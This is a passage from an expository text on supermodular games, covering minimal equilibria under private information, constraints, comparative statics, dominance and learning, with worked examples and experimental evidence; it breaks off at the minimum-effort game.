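Best responses can jump even when payoffs are continuous. Suppose a player chooses y between 0 and 1 and receives y(x − ½), where x is the opponent's strategy. The player chooses 0 when x is below ½ and 1 when x is above ½, and is indifferent at ½. The lowest best response at ½ is therefore 0 and jumps only above ½, so the jump doesn't affect a run in which x rises towards ½. In general, when payoffs are continuous, the lowest best responses along a rising run converge to the lowest best response to the run's limit.

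If payoffs are not continuous, the iteration can restart from its limit. The limit is still at or below every equilibrium, and no player's lowest best response to it is below their current strategy. In the first example, a second run starts at ½, moves to ¾ and then ⅞, and tends to 1. A best-response map with infinitely many jumps may need infinitely many restarts.

### Private information

In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called a type, such as the player's own costs. A strategy assigns an action to every type the player might have. One strategy is higher than another if it assigns at least as high an action to every type, ignoring sets of types with probability zero. The minimal Bayesian equilibrium is therefore the one in which every type of every player takes an action no higher than in any other equilibrium.

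Milgrom and Roberts credit Vives with showing that a supermodular game stays supermodular when players have private information about its payoffs. This holds because expected payoffs are weighted sums, which preserve both supermodularity and increasing differences. For example, Diamond's search game remains supermodular when traders are uncertain about each other's search costs. Vives dates his results for general actions and types to his 1990 paper.

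Suppose two firms decide whether to adopt a technology. A firm that adopts gets a value that depends on its type, plus 1 if the other firm also adopts, and a firm that stays out gets 0. Each firm knows its own type and uses it to estimate the other's.

| Firm's type | Value of adopting alone | Chance the other is high | Chance the other is middle | Chance the other is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
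| Middle | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Low | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The run from the bottom starts with no type adopting. In the first round, only high types adopt. A middle type then expects the other firm to adopt with probability 0.3, so it gains 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 by adopting. Once middle types also adopt, a low type expects the other firm to adopt with probability 0.4, so it would lose 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 by adopting. In the minimal equilibrium, high and middle types therefore adopt and low types stay out. In another equilibrium, every type adopts.

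With finitely many types, the earlier step count applies if we treat each type of each player as a separate coordinate. The example has six coordinates with two levels each, so the run reaches the equilibrium after at most six rounds.

In this example, higher types take higher actions. Vives and Van Zandt, in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, give conditions under which this holds in the least and greatest equilibria. Vives summarises them as follows:

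- Payoffs are supermodular in a player's own action and have increasing differences in that action and the others' actions.
- Payoffs also have increasing differences in a player's own action and everyone's types.
- A player with a higher type puts more weight on the others having high types. Formally, the player's beliefs rise in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the probability that the others' types exceed any given level never falls.

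The third condition holds if types are affiliated, a strong form of positive dependence. For types with a joint density, affiliation means that the logarithm of the density is supermodular.

Iteration from the bottom shows why these conditions work. At the start every type takes the lowest action, so no player's action falls as their type rises. If this holds in one round, it also holds in the next. By the second condition, a higher type has more reason to choose a high action. It also expects the others to have higher types and so to take higher actions, which gives it still more reason. Each player's lowest best response therefore does not fall as their type rises, and this property carries over to the limit. Other equilibria may lack the property, but they all lie between the least and the greatest equilibria.

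Without the condition on beliefs, a minimal equilibrium still exists, but actions in it may not rise with type. Suppose high types are 90 per cent sure that the other firm is low, low types are 90 per cent sure that it is high, and middle types are 90 per cent sure that it is middle, with the remaining probability divided equally. High types adopt first. Low types then adopt because they expect the other firm to be high. Middle types stay out because they expect the other firm to adopt with probability only 0.1.

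If each player has only two actions, a strategy that rises with type is defined by a cutoff, so the search is for one number per player even when there are infinitely many types. Vives uses such cutoffs to analyse global games (discussed later), in which a little private information can leave only one equilibrium.

### Several periods

In an extensive-form game, players move in sequence and may observe earlier moves. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if every player's plan is optimal after every possible history. In *Extensive-Form Games and Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2004) proved that the subgame-perfect equilibria of an extensive-form game with strategic complementarities form a non-empty complete lattice. He also found that very few extensive-form games have strategic complementarities.

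A sequential price game shows the difficulty. Firm 1 sets a low, middle or high price, and firm 2 sees it before setting its own. Firm 2's strategy therefore consists of three replies, one for each price. Suppose firm 2 raises only its reply to the middle price. This changes its profit by some amount g if firm 1 sets the middle price, and by nothing if firm 1 sets the low or high price, because firm 2 then uses a different reply. As firm 1's price rises, the change in firm 2's profit goes from 0 to g and back to 0. Increasing differences require that this change never decrease, so g must be 0.

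Firm 2 would have to be indifferent between all its replies to the middle price, which is rarely true. Reversing the order of those replies only changes g to −g. The weaker single-crossing condition also fails unless g is 0.

The game can still be easy to solve by working backwards. With continuous prices and the demand from the earlier price game, firm 2's best reply to p₁ is (10 + p₁)/4. Firm 1 anticipates this and maximises p₁(12.5 − 1.75p₁), which gives p₁ ≈ 3.57 and p₂ ≈ 3.39. Both prices are above the 3.33 that the firms charge when they move simultaneously.

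When players have private information in a game with several periods, a player's move can reveal something about that player's type. Beliefs therefore depend on the players' strategies, whereas in a one-period game the types alone determine them. *On the existence of monotone pure-strategy perfect Bayesian equilibrium in games with complementarities* gives conditions under which these multi-period games still have equilibria in which actions rise with type.

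Complementarity is more likely to hold when players commit to a whole path of actions at the start, as in the multi-period arms race of Milgrom and Roberts.

### Very many players over time

Mean-field games avoid much of the difficulty with reactions. They describe the limit of a game as the number of similar players goes to infinity, so no single player affects the distribution of the others. Each player takes the path of that distribution as given and does not need to plan for how others would react to a deviation.

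Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Mean Field Games*, study players who each control a one-dimensional state X, such as a position or a stock of capital, which may also be subject to random shocks. A player chooses a control α to minimise the expected value of

∫ [f(t, Xₜ, μₜ) + l(t, Xₜ, αₜ)] dt + g(X_T, μ_T),

where the integral runs from time 0 to time T and μₜ is the distribution of the players' states at time t. The functions f and g give the costs that depend on the population, and l gives the cost of control. A solution is a path of distributions that reproduces itself: if players take μ as given and choose optimally, the distribution of their states is again μ.

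One path is higher than another if its distribution first-order stochastically dominates the other's at almost every time. The costs are submodular if a higher population distribution never increases the extra cost of being in a higher state. Since players minimise costs, this corresponds to increasing differences in payoffs. Tarski's theorem then gives a minimal and a maximal solution, even if costs jump as the population distribution changes.

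A deterministic case of one of their examples has two solutions. Every player starts at −0.3, moves for one unit of time at a chosen speed a, and finishes at x. Each player minimises a²/2 + (x − m)², where the target m is 1 if the population's average final position is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If players expect m = 0, their best speed is 0.2 and they finish at −0.1, so the average is negative and m is 0. If they expect m = 1, their best speed is about 0.87 and they finish at about 0.57, so the average is positive and m is 1. The first solution is the minimal one.

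Dianetti and colleagues also prove that repeatedly computing best responses converges to the minimal solution if the starting path is suitably low. *A unifying framework for submodular mean field games* (Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to other kinds of decision, including when to stop a process, and to shocks that hit all players together. The iteration needs continuity conditions that the existence proof does not, as in games with finitely many players.

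Many results on mean-field games instead rely on the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition, which is used to prove that the solution is unique. Dianetti and colleagues say that submodularity roughly implies an opposite inequality, and submodularity allows several solutions.

### Constraints that link the players

Yu's version of Zhou's theorem covers games in which one player's choice can limit another's. Its main requirement is that the set of feasible profiles be a sublattice, meaning that the player-by-player minimum and maximum of any two feasible profiles are also feasible. If this set is also closed and compact, and payoffs are upper semicontinuous in each player's own strategy, the equilibria of a game with finitely many players form a complete lattice.

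For example, suppose a rule in the simultaneous price game requires firm 2's price to exceed firm 1's by at least 1. The feasible prices form a sublattice. In every equilibrium the rule binds, so p₂ = p₁ + 1. Firm 2 would raise its price if p₁ were below 2, and firm 1 would lower its price if p₁ were above 11/3. Every p₁ from 2 to 11/3 gives an equilibrium, and the minimal one is (2, 3).

A shared capacity limit does not satisfy the requirement. If two players choose non-negative amounts with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are feasible but their componentwise maximum, (1, 1), is not. If each player wants as much as possible, every division of the full capacity is an equilibrium. No two of these equilibria are comparable, so they are all minimal, and there is no least equilibrium.

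### Several minimal equilibria

A game can also lack a least equilibrium when a player has several lowest best responses that are not comparable. Suppose a firm can run project A, project B, both or neither, and a supplier can invest or not. The firm earns 1 if it runs at least one project, and another 1 if it runs both and the supplier invests. The supplier gains ½ from investing if the firm runs both projects and loses at least ½ otherwise.

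If the supplier does not invest, the firm is indifferent between running project A, project B or both. If the supplier invests, the firm runs both. The game has three equilibria: A without investment, B without investment, and both projects with investment. The first two are minimal, but neither lies below the other.

Che, Kim and Kojima (2019) develop a theory for such games in *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics*, requiring best responses to rise only in the weak set order. A set S′ is higher than S in this order if every element of S has an element of S′ at or above it, and every element of S′ has an element of S at or below it. The firm's best responses rise in the weak set order but not in the strong set order, because the meet of A and B is to run neither project.

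One of their applications is a game between firms whose divisions disagree about investment. Each firm may choose any plan that is Pareto optimal for its divisions, so that no other plan makes one division better off without making another worse off. The firm may have no single payoff function to maximise, but its set of Pareto optimal plans still rises in the weak set order when other firms invest more.

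Under the weak set order and some topological conditions, Che and colleagues prove that equilibria exist and that at least one is minimal, but there may be no least one. Both halves of the order matter. *On Smithson's fixed point theorem for order preserving multifunctions* studies maps that satisfy only the upward half, and gives an example whose fixed points are all the numbers in (0, 1], a set with no minimal element. A map that sends 0 to 1, and every positive x to both x and 1, has the same fixed points.

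Iteration can still find an equilibrium in these games, but which one it finds may depend on the responses chosen. In the project game, a run that starts with no projects and no investment stops at a minimal equilibrium if the firm responds with A alone. If the firm responds with both projects, which is equally profitable, the supplier invests and the run stops at the greatest equilibrium. Che and colleagues warn that when the strategy set has several minimal points and no lowest point, a run that starts from a minimal point may miss the minimal equilibria.

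## How does the minimal equilibrium move when the game changes?

If a change in the game gives every player at least as much reason as before to choose higher strategies, the minimal equilibrium rises or stays the same. A small change in one player's incentives may shift several other players' strategies. When incentives to choose higher strategies weaken, the minimal equilibrium can fall even if the old one is still an equilibrium.

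### The theorem and its proof

Let t be a parameter that affects payoffs, such as a subsidy, and suppose the game is supermodular for every value of t. Suppose also that each player's payoff has increasing differences in the player's own strategy and t, meaning that the gain from moving to a higher strategy never falls as t rises. For smooth payoffs, this condition is ∂²uᵢ/∂s∂t ≥ 0 for every component s of player i's strategy. Milgrom and Roberts prove that under these conditions the minimal and greatest equilibria never fall as t rises.

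Again, the equilibria depend only on what each player gains by changing its action. If each of the five firms in the earlier example is paid 10 whether or not it adopts the standard, no firm's gain from adopting changes, so the equilibria stay the same. Paying only the adopters raises that gain.

For the proof, let b(x, t) be the profile of lowest best responses to x when the parameter is t. Topkis's theorem applies to t just as it does to the other players' strategies, so b rises with t as well as with x. Now take t ≤ t′. Any profile x with b(x, t′) ≤ x also satisfies

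b(x, t) ≤ b(x, t′) ≤ x.

The set {x : b(x, t′) ≤ x} is therefore contained in {x : b(x, t) ≤ x}. The minimal equilibrium at t, e(t), is the infimum of {x : b(x, t) ≤ x}, and likewise for t′. The infimum of a subset is at least as high as that of the set containing it, so e(t) ≤ e(t′). *Micro Lecture Notes* (2021) gives this proof under the weaker conditions that use only the ranking of payoffs.

Lippman, Mamer and McCardle's *Comparative statics in non-cooperative games via transfinitely iterated play* (1987) had already compared equilibria by iterating best responses that rise with a parameter. Milgrom and Roberts describe their contribution as identifying the lowest and highest equilibria as the ones that rise. They credit Joel Sobel with an independent version for strategies that are lists of numbers.

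The parameter can be a list, such as the thresholds of all five firms. If one firm's threshold falls while another's rises, the theorem gives no comparison.

### Direct effects and feedback

The five firms have thresholds 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4, and their minimal equilibrium is 11100. Suppose firm 4's threshold falls from 4 to 3. With three other firms adopting, firm 4's gain from adopting rises from −½ to ½, so it adopts. Firm 5 then has four other adopters, so it adopts too. The minimal equilibrium moves from 11100 to 11111, which is now the only equilibrium.

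Firm 4's move is the direct effect of the change, since firm 4 would make it even if the other firms did not move. Firm 5's move is feedback, since firm 5's payoff formula has not changed and it moves only because firm 4 did.

We can calculate the two effects in the earlier price game, where firm i's best response is (10 + pⱼ)/4 and both equilibrium prices are 10/3. Suppose firm 1's demand rises by 4 units at every price, so that its best response becomes (14 + p₂)/4. If firm 2 kept its old price, firm 1 would raise its price by 1. But firm 2 also raises its price, which leads firm 1 to raise its own slightly more. The new equilibrium prices are 4.40 for firm 1 and 3.60 for firm 2, increases of about 1.07 and 0.27.

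Feedback can never undo a direct effect of this kind. Since e(t) ≤ e(t′),

bᵢ(e(t), t′) ≤ bᵢ(e(t′), t′) = eᵢ(t′),

so each player ends at least as high as the direct effect alone would take them. Cournot competition has no such guarantee. With price A − x₁ − x₂, if firm 1's unit cost falls by 3 and firm 2's by 1, firm 2 ends up producing ⅓ of a unit less, because firm 1's expansion outweighs firm 2's own cost saving.

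### How large is the change?

Economists traditionally answer such questions with the implicit function theorem. They write the players' first-order conditions as a system F(x, t) = 0 and differentiate it, which gives

dx/dt = −(∂F/∂x)⁻¹ ∂F/∂t.

This requires smooth payoffs, strategies that are not at the edge of their range, and an invertible matrix ∂F/∂x. It can't be used in the five-firm example, where there is nothing to differentiate. The result describes a small change near one equilibrium. The order-based method needs none of these assumptions, and Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Comparing Equilibria*, point out that it also handles discrete changes, multiple equilibria and equilibria that do not vary smoothly.

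The price of this generality is that we learn the direction of the change but not its size. A variant of a search game in *Micro Lecture Notes* shows how much the size can vary. Each trader chooses an effort xᵢ between 0 and 1 and receives

xᵢ(a + g(m)) − xᵢ²/2, with g(m) = 3m² − 2m³,

where m is the average effort of the others and a is a return to effort that does not depend on them. The best response is a + g(m), or 1 if that is greater than 1. In every equilibrium all traders exert the same effort.

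| Return a | Minimal equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Greatest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.072 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | none | 1 |

At an equilibrium with effort x below 1, x = a + g(x), and differentiating gives dx/da = 1/(1 − g′(x)). The direct effect of a is 1, and feedback multiplies it by this factor, which is about 2.2 at the minimal equilibrium for a = 0.072. Raising a from there to 0.1 makes the minimal equilibrium jump from 0.1 to 1, whereas extrapolating with the derivative would give about 0.16. The minimal and middle equilibria meet when a is about 0.096, where g′(x) = 1 and the formula divides by zero, and both disappear when a is larger.

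If we know the payoffs, we can still find how far the minimal equilibrium moves by computing it before and after the change. If we know only that the game belongs to some class, *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (2013) proposes bounding the largest effect that the change could have on any game in the class.

The paradox in its title, which comes from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, shows that higher strategies need not mean higher payoffs. Firm A sells in two markets and firm B only in the second. The price in the first market is fixed at 50, the price in the second is 200 minus total sales there, and each firm's cost is half the square of its total output. In equilibrium each firm sells 50 units in the second market and earns 3,750. When the price in the first market rises to 55, firm A starts selling 8 units there. This raises its marginal cost, so it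 cuts its sales in the second market to 47, and firm B expands to 51. Firm A's profit falls to 3,721.5, while firm B's rises to 3,901.5.

The game is supermodular if selling less in the second market counts as higher for firm A, and all three quantities move as the theorem predicts. Firm A loses because firm B's higher strategy hurts it. With positive spillovers, if a rise in t does not lower any player's payoff at given strategies, every player is at least as well off in the new minimal equilibrium as in the old one.

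### When does the minimal equilibrium strictly rise?

The theorem allows the minimal equilibrium to stay the same. If firm 4's threshold falls from 4 to 3.6, its gain from adopting at 11100 is still negative, at −0.1, so the minimal equilibrium doesn't change. It moves only once the threshold is below 3.5.

When the parameter rises from t to t′, one evaluation of the lowest best-response map b is enough to determine whether the minimal equilibrium e(t) strictly rises. It does if and only if b(e(t), t′) ≠ e(t), meaning that at least one player's lowest best response to the old minimal equilibrium has risen. If none has, the old profile is still an equilibrium, and it is still the minimal one because the minimal equilibrium cannot fall. If at least one has, the old profile is no longer a fixed point of b, so the minimal equilibrium must have risen.

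For smooth payoffs, the minimal equilibrium strictly rises with t if some player's strategy was strictly inside its range and ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂t is positive there. That player's marginal payoff at the old equilibrium was zero before the change and is positive after it, so the player wants to move up. The increase then spreads to any player whose strategy is also inside its range and whose marginal payoff strictly rises with the first player's strategy, and from there to others in the same way. This is why a rise in one firm's demand raises both prices in the price game.

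A partnership game in *Micro Lecture Notes* shows that the test can fail no matter how large the change is. Two partners supply inputs s₁ and s₂ and share the output, t(s₁s₂)^¼, equally. Each unit of input costs its supplier 1. The equilibria are (0, 0) and the profile in which both partners supply (t/8)². Doubling t from 8 to 16 raises each partner's input in the greater equilibrium from 1 to 4. The minimal equilibrium stays at (0, 0) because higher productivity does not benefit a partner whose colleague supplies no input.

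Strictness also matters when several choices are optimal. Che and colleagues show that, for a single decision-maker, if a rise in the parameter strictly increases the gain from every upward move, then every optimal choice after the rise is at or above every optimal choice before it. The choice therefore cannot fall, however the person breaks ties, though it may stay the same.

### Starting from the old equilibrium

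After an upward change, the old minimal equilibrium lies at or below the new one, so upward iteration can start there and still reach the new one. When firm 4's threshold falls to 3, a run from 11100 reaches 11111 in two rounds, whereas a run from 00000 needs five.

The saving grows when a modeller wants the minimal equilibrium for many values of t. If the modeller works from the lowest value to the highest, each run can start where the previous one ended. No coordinate falls during the sweep, so with d coordinates of N levels each, the sweep takes at most d(N − 1) rounds, plus one round for each value of t to confirm the result.

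Downward changes are different. Return to the original thresholds and suppose that firm 1's rises from 0 to 1. Now no firm wants to adopt alone, and the minimal equilibrium falls from 11100 to 00000. Yet 11100 is still an equilibrium, because firm 1 sees two other adopters and needs only one. A run that starts at 11100 stops there immediately and misses the new minimal equilibrium. After a downward change, the modeller has to start again from the bottom or from another known lower bound. (For the greatest equilibrium it is the other way round, and the old one is a valid start only after a downward change.)

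If some incentives rise and others fall, one can first compute the minimal equilibrium with only the decreases applied. It lies at or below the minimal equilibrium with all the changes, so the final computation can start from there.

The same asymmetry affects what players do. Three firms that have already adopted the standard have no reason to abandon it when firm 1's threshold rises to 1, although the minimal equilibrium is now for nobody to adopt. For the two-action games that Neary studies, his results imply that players who start from any old equilibrium and best-respond one at a time, in any order, reach the lowest new equilibrium at or above it if incentives have risen, and the highest new equilibrium at or below it if they have fallen.

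A temporary change can therefore have a lasting effect. If firm 4's threshold falls to 3 and later returns to 4, the minimal equilibrium goes from 11100 to 11111 and back. Firms that revise by best responses go to 11111 and stay there, so an analyst who assumes that the minimal equilibrium is always played would wrongly predict that firms 4 and 5 leave again.

### Equilibria in between

In the search game, raising a from 0 to 0.072 lowers the middle equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.34, although it gives every trader more reason to exert effort. The middle equilibrium is a tipping point. When average effort is below it, best responses lead down to the minimal equilibrium, and when average effort is above it, they lead up to the greatest. With the stronger incentive, best responses lead up from a lower average effort, so the tipping point falls.

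Che and colleagues prove that the set of equilibria as a whole still rises in the weak set order. Here, the old equilibrium at 0.5 has a new one above it at 1, and the new equilibrium at 0.34 has an old one below it at 0. The set need not rise in the strong set order, a stricter condition that Topkis's theorem gives for a single player's best responses. In the partnership game, that order would require the higher of the old input 1 and the new input 0 to be an equilibrium input at t = 16, and it is not.

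If all traders exert effort 0.5 when a rises to 0.072, their successive best responses are 0.57, 0.68, 0.83, 0.99 and then 1, so effort moves away from the middle equilibrium, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.34. Echenique (2002), in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*, proves a general version of this for games with complementarities. An increase in a parameter sets off learning that leads to higher strategies, and any continuous way of selecting one equilibrium for each parameter value that fails to rise with the parameter must select unstable equilibria. Vives and Vravosinos note that the upward movement also occurs under other adaptive processes, including fictitious play, in which players respond to the past frequencies of the others' choices.

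With one variable, the equilibrium x changes with the parameter a at the rate dx/da = 1/(1 − g′(x)). If g′(x) is below 1, this rate is positive and the equilibrium is stable, because each round of best responses shrinks a small deviation. If g′(x) is above 1, the rate is negative and deviations grow. Paul Samuelson called this link between stability and the direction of change the correspondence principle, and Vives and Vravosinos describe Echenique's result as a global version for many variables.

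The result requires continuity. If a rule selects the greatest equilibrium when a = 0 and the minimal one when a = 0.072, effort falls from 1 to 0.1, and both equilibria are stable. The learning result rules out this fall, because traders who start at 1 have no reason to leave it when a rises.

Conversely, *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities* (Echenique, 2004) shows that, under additional regularity conditions, selections that rise with the parameter pick stable equilibria. Without such conditions, even the minimal equilibrium can be unstable. In the partnership game, it never falls as t rises, but it is unstable at t = 8 because a partner's best response to an input of 0.001 is 0.1, the best response to 0.1 is about 0.46, and repeated best responses keep climbing towards 1.

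## Do players who reason or learn end up at the minimal equilibrium?

Players who avoid dominated strategies, or who learn from what others have done, end up between the minimal equilibrium and the greatest one. If the game has only one equilibrium, they reach it. If it has several, theory alone does not determine where play settles. In laboratory experiments with the same set of equilibria, some groups have gone to the lowest and others to the highest.

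### What reasoning rules out

A strategy is strongly dominated if some other strategy gives the player a strictly higher payoff whatever the others do. A rational player never uses one. Players who know that the others are rational can rule out the others' dominated strategies, which may make more of their own strategies dominated, and so on. Milgrom and Roberts prove that in a supermodular game each player has a lowest and a highest strategy that survives every round of this elimination. The lowest surviving strategies together form the minimal equilibrium, and the highest form the greatest equilibrium.

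The key step shows how much one round removes. Suppose player i knows that the others will play at or above their strategies in some profile z. Let l be player i's lowest best response to z, and let s be any strategy that is not at or above l. Then the join s ∨ l does better than s against every x₋ᵢ ≥ z₋ᵢ:

uᵢ(s ∨ l, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ)
≥ uᵢ(s ∨ l, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s, z₋ᵢ)
≥ uᵢ(l, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s ∧ l, z₋ᵢ)
> 0.

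The first inequality follows from increasing differences and the second from supermodularity in the player's own strategy. The last inequality is strict because s ∧ l lies below l, the lowest best response, and so is not a best response. So s is dominated, and one round of deletion raises the lower bound on play from z to b(z). One round cannot raise the bound further, because b(z) consists of best responses to a profile that is still possible. Repeated deletion therefore raises the lower bound through the same profiles as iteration from the bottom.

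In the five-firm example, staying out is dominated for firm 1, then firm 2, then firm 3. The deletion stops there because firms 4 and 5 each want to adopt only if the other does. The surviving profiles are 11100, 11110, 11101 and 11111. Since 11110 and 11101 are not equilibria, firms 4 and 5 can both reason correctly and still regret their choices.

The same bounds apply to several other theories of play:

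- A rationalizable strategy is a best response to some belief about the others, who themselves choose best responses to some belief, and so on.
- In a mixed equilibrium, players randomise independently.
- In a correlated equilibrium, players condition their choices on signals that may be related. For example, all five firms could watch a coin toss and play 11100 after heads and 11111 after tails.

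All of these use only strategies that survive the deletion, so they never go below the minimal equilibrium or above the greatest.

When the smallest and largest equilibria coincide, players can reach equilibrium by reasoning alone. In the earlier price game, each round of deletion leaves only the prices between those that iteration reaches from the bottom and from the top, so only 10/3 survives every round. Milgrom and Roberts also prove uniqueness for price games with logit demand and with constant elasticity of substitution. If a game treats all its players alike, its smallest and largest equilibria are symmetric, so the equilibrium is unique if there is only one symmetric equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts use this shortcut for their arms race game.

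The number of rounds affects whether anyone could do the reasoning, because each round requires another layer of knowledge about what the others know. The five firms need three layers, which is plausible. The slow climb with 1,000 levels also has a unique equilibrium, but reaching it takes 1,998 layers.

### Weakly dominated strategies

A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Deleting such strategies can remove the minimal equilibrium itself. Sobel (2019), in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games*, gives this example, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

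| | R (lower) | L (higher) |
|---|---|---|
| U (highest) | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| M | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| D (lowest) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The minimal equilibrium is (D, R) and the greatest is (U, L). M does as well as D against R and better against L, so D is weakly dominated. Once D is eliminated, L is better than R against both remaining rows. The row player then chooses U, so only the greatest equilibrium survives.

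Sobel proves that in finite games the surviving strategies still have a lowest and a highest profile, both of which are pure equilibria. The proof resembles the one for strong dominance, except that the lower bound uses the highest best response to the lowest profile instead of the lowest best response. If two strategies do equally well against the lowest profile, increasing differences ensure that the higher strategy does at least as well against every higher profile.

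A cautious player, who thinks that every choice by the others is possible, therefore has a reason to break ties upwards. But the ½ in the five firms' payoffs prevents ties, so weak dominance removes nothing more in that game. The order in which strategies are deleted can also affect the result. Sobel cites a condition by Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels under which the order is essentially irrelevant. It requires that whenever one player is indifferent between two strategies, given what the others do, the others are indifferent too. The game in the table meets this condition.

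### Learning from experience

Most people who play a game repeatedly look at what happened before. In the simplest model, each player best-responds to the previous round. In fictitious play, players use all past rounds, and Bayesian learners update a prior belief. Milgrom and Roberts cover all of these with a single condition. A process is adaptive if, for any date T, there is a later date after which every player's choice lies between the lowest best response to the lowest strategies played since T and the highest best response to the highest strategies played since T.

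This is a weak requirement. Suppose firms 2 and 3 have recently charged the price pairs (2, 5) and (3, 4). Firm 1 may respond as if firm 2 could charge anything from 2 to 3 and firm 3 anything from 4 to 5, in any combination. The condition excludes players who never stop responding to the distant past, such as one who always responds to the first round. It also excludes players who keep experimenting with strategies at random, although Milgrom and Roberts show that their result still holds for the dates on which nobody experiments.

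They prove that adaptive play in a finite supermodular game eventually stays between the minimal and the greatest equilibrium. All play is at or above the bottom profile x⁰. If all play from some date onwards is at or above xᵏ, then by the definition of adaptive learning, all play from some later date onwards is at or above b(xᵏ) = xᵏ⁺¹. The lower bound therefore rises through the sequence x⁰, x¹, … until it reaches the minimal equilibrium. The same argument from the top gives the upper bound.

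No such result holds for games in general. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in a two-player game. Supermodular games can also have cycles, such as the earlier one between 11110 and 11101, but only between the bounds.

The theorem therefore implies a single outcome if the minimal and maximal equilibria coincide, and otherwise only a range between them. Players who start from their lowest strategies and repeatedly best-respond reach the minimal equilibrium, but players who start elsewhere may reach another one. *On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games* states that a unique equilibrium is globally stable, but that when there are several, none can be. Some games with complementarities have no locally stable equilibrium.

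Sobel narrows the range of outcomes for players who learn cautiously, meaning that they give some weight to everything the others have done recently. Their play eventually stays within the bounds set by weak dominance, so they can leave the minimal equilibrium of the game in the table. He is careful not to rely too much on this result, because other plausible evolutionary processes converge to outcomes in which players use weakly dominated strategies.

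### Why mixed equilibria are unlikely to last

The bounds allow equilibria in which players randomise. In the five-firm game, firms 4 and 5 can each adopt with probability ½ while the other three adopt with certainty. If firm 5 adopts with probability q, firm 4 gains q − ½ by adopting, so it is indifferent at q = ½, and the same holds with the two firms swapped.

A small error in beliefs is enough to move the firms away from this equilibrium. If each of the two firms believes that the other adopts with probability 0.51, both strictly prefer to adopt. Each then sees the other adopt and has no reason to lower its estimate, so both keep adopting and never return to tossing coins. If the estimates had been 0.49, both firms would have stayed out. Chance can also start the process, since two firms that toss coins both adopt a quarter of the time.

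Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, prove this for any game with strictly increasing differences in which at least two players randomise. They assume that players maximise their current payoff given their beliefs, and that a player does not lower her forecast when every choice she sees is at least as high as any she thought possible. Fictitious play satisfies the second assumption, and so does Bayesian learning if the strategies a player thinks possible can be ranked from low to high. Strictness matters because it makes players overshoot. When their beliefs rise slightly, they respond with strategies at or above every one they were willing to use before.

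A common defence of mixed equilibria, due to John Harsanyi, is that players don't literally randomise. Each has small private reasons for preferring one action, which make their behaviour look random to the others. Echenique and Edlin show that these equilibria are also unstable, but only if the mistake in beliefs is large relative to the private reasons. If private reasons change a firm's gain from adopting by at most 0.005, both firms still adopt when they hold a belief of 0.51. If private reasons can change the gain by 0.1, some firms with that belief will stay out, and the argument fails.

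*Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities* (Echenique, 2003) shows that when each player chooses a single number, the set of all equilibria, including mixed ones, is a complete lattice whose smallest and largest members are pure. This approach doesn't extend to players who choose several things at once, because their mixed strategies need not form a lattice. Che and colleagues have since extended comparative statics to mixed equilibria without requiring a lattice.

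### An experiment with one equilibrium

Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, tested whether people converge better when a game is supermodular. In their game, player 1's production harms player 2. Player 1 announces a per-unit subsidy p₁ to be paid to player 2, and player 2 announces a per-unit tax p₂ to be paid by player 1. Player 1 then decides how much to produce. Both pay a fine if their announcements differ, and player 2's is β(p₁ − p₂)².

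The experimenters could vary β without moving the equilibrium, in which both players announce 16 out of a possible range from 0 to 40. Player 1 always does best by matching player 2's announcement. With the parameters they used, the cross derivative of player 2's payoff is 2β − 40, so the game is supermodular when β is at least 20. In total, 324 students took part in 27 sessions of 60 rounds, with new random pairs in every round. The table shows what they did in the last 20 rounds, holding player 1's fine constant:

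| β | Slope of player 2's best response | Player 1 announces 16 | Player 2 announces 16 | Player 2 within 1 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 5.3% | 6.2% | 30.2% |
| 18 | −0.03 | 13.3% | 19.8% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0 | 24.5% | 27.5% | 57.8% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 21.7% | 32.1% | 65.0% |

Raising β from 0 to 18 improved convergence significantly, although the game was still not supermodular. Raising it from 18 to 20, or from 20 to 40, made no significant difference. This may be because player 2's best response is already almost flat at 18, so player 1's mistakes hardly affect it and crossing the threshold for supermodularity changes little. In simulations with a learning model fitted to the data, Chen and Gazzale found that most of these differences persisted in the long run.

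Simple best-response learning converges even when β is 0, so the poor results there suggest that the students were not following it. They also often missed the equilibrium when the game was supermodular. At β = 20, announcing 16 is player 2's best choice whatever player 1 does, but students in that role chose exactly 16 little more than a quarter of the time. They had little reason to be exact, because missing by one cost player 2 about 1.4 cents and player 1 half a cent.

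For learning, having a unique equilibrium may matter as much as complementarity. Chen and Gazzale discuss an experiment by James Cox and Mark Walker on Cournot duopolies, which are supermodular once the order on one firm's output is reversed. When the duopoly had a single stable equilibrium, subjects learned to play it after a few periods. When it had an unstable equilibrium in the middle and one at each boundary, subjects played none of the three. The boundary equilibria are the minimal and greatest equilibria in the reversed order. In each, one firm produces more than the other, so the firms would have had to settle which one would produce less.

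### The minimum-effort game

The best-known evidence on games with many equilibria comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each subject chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60.

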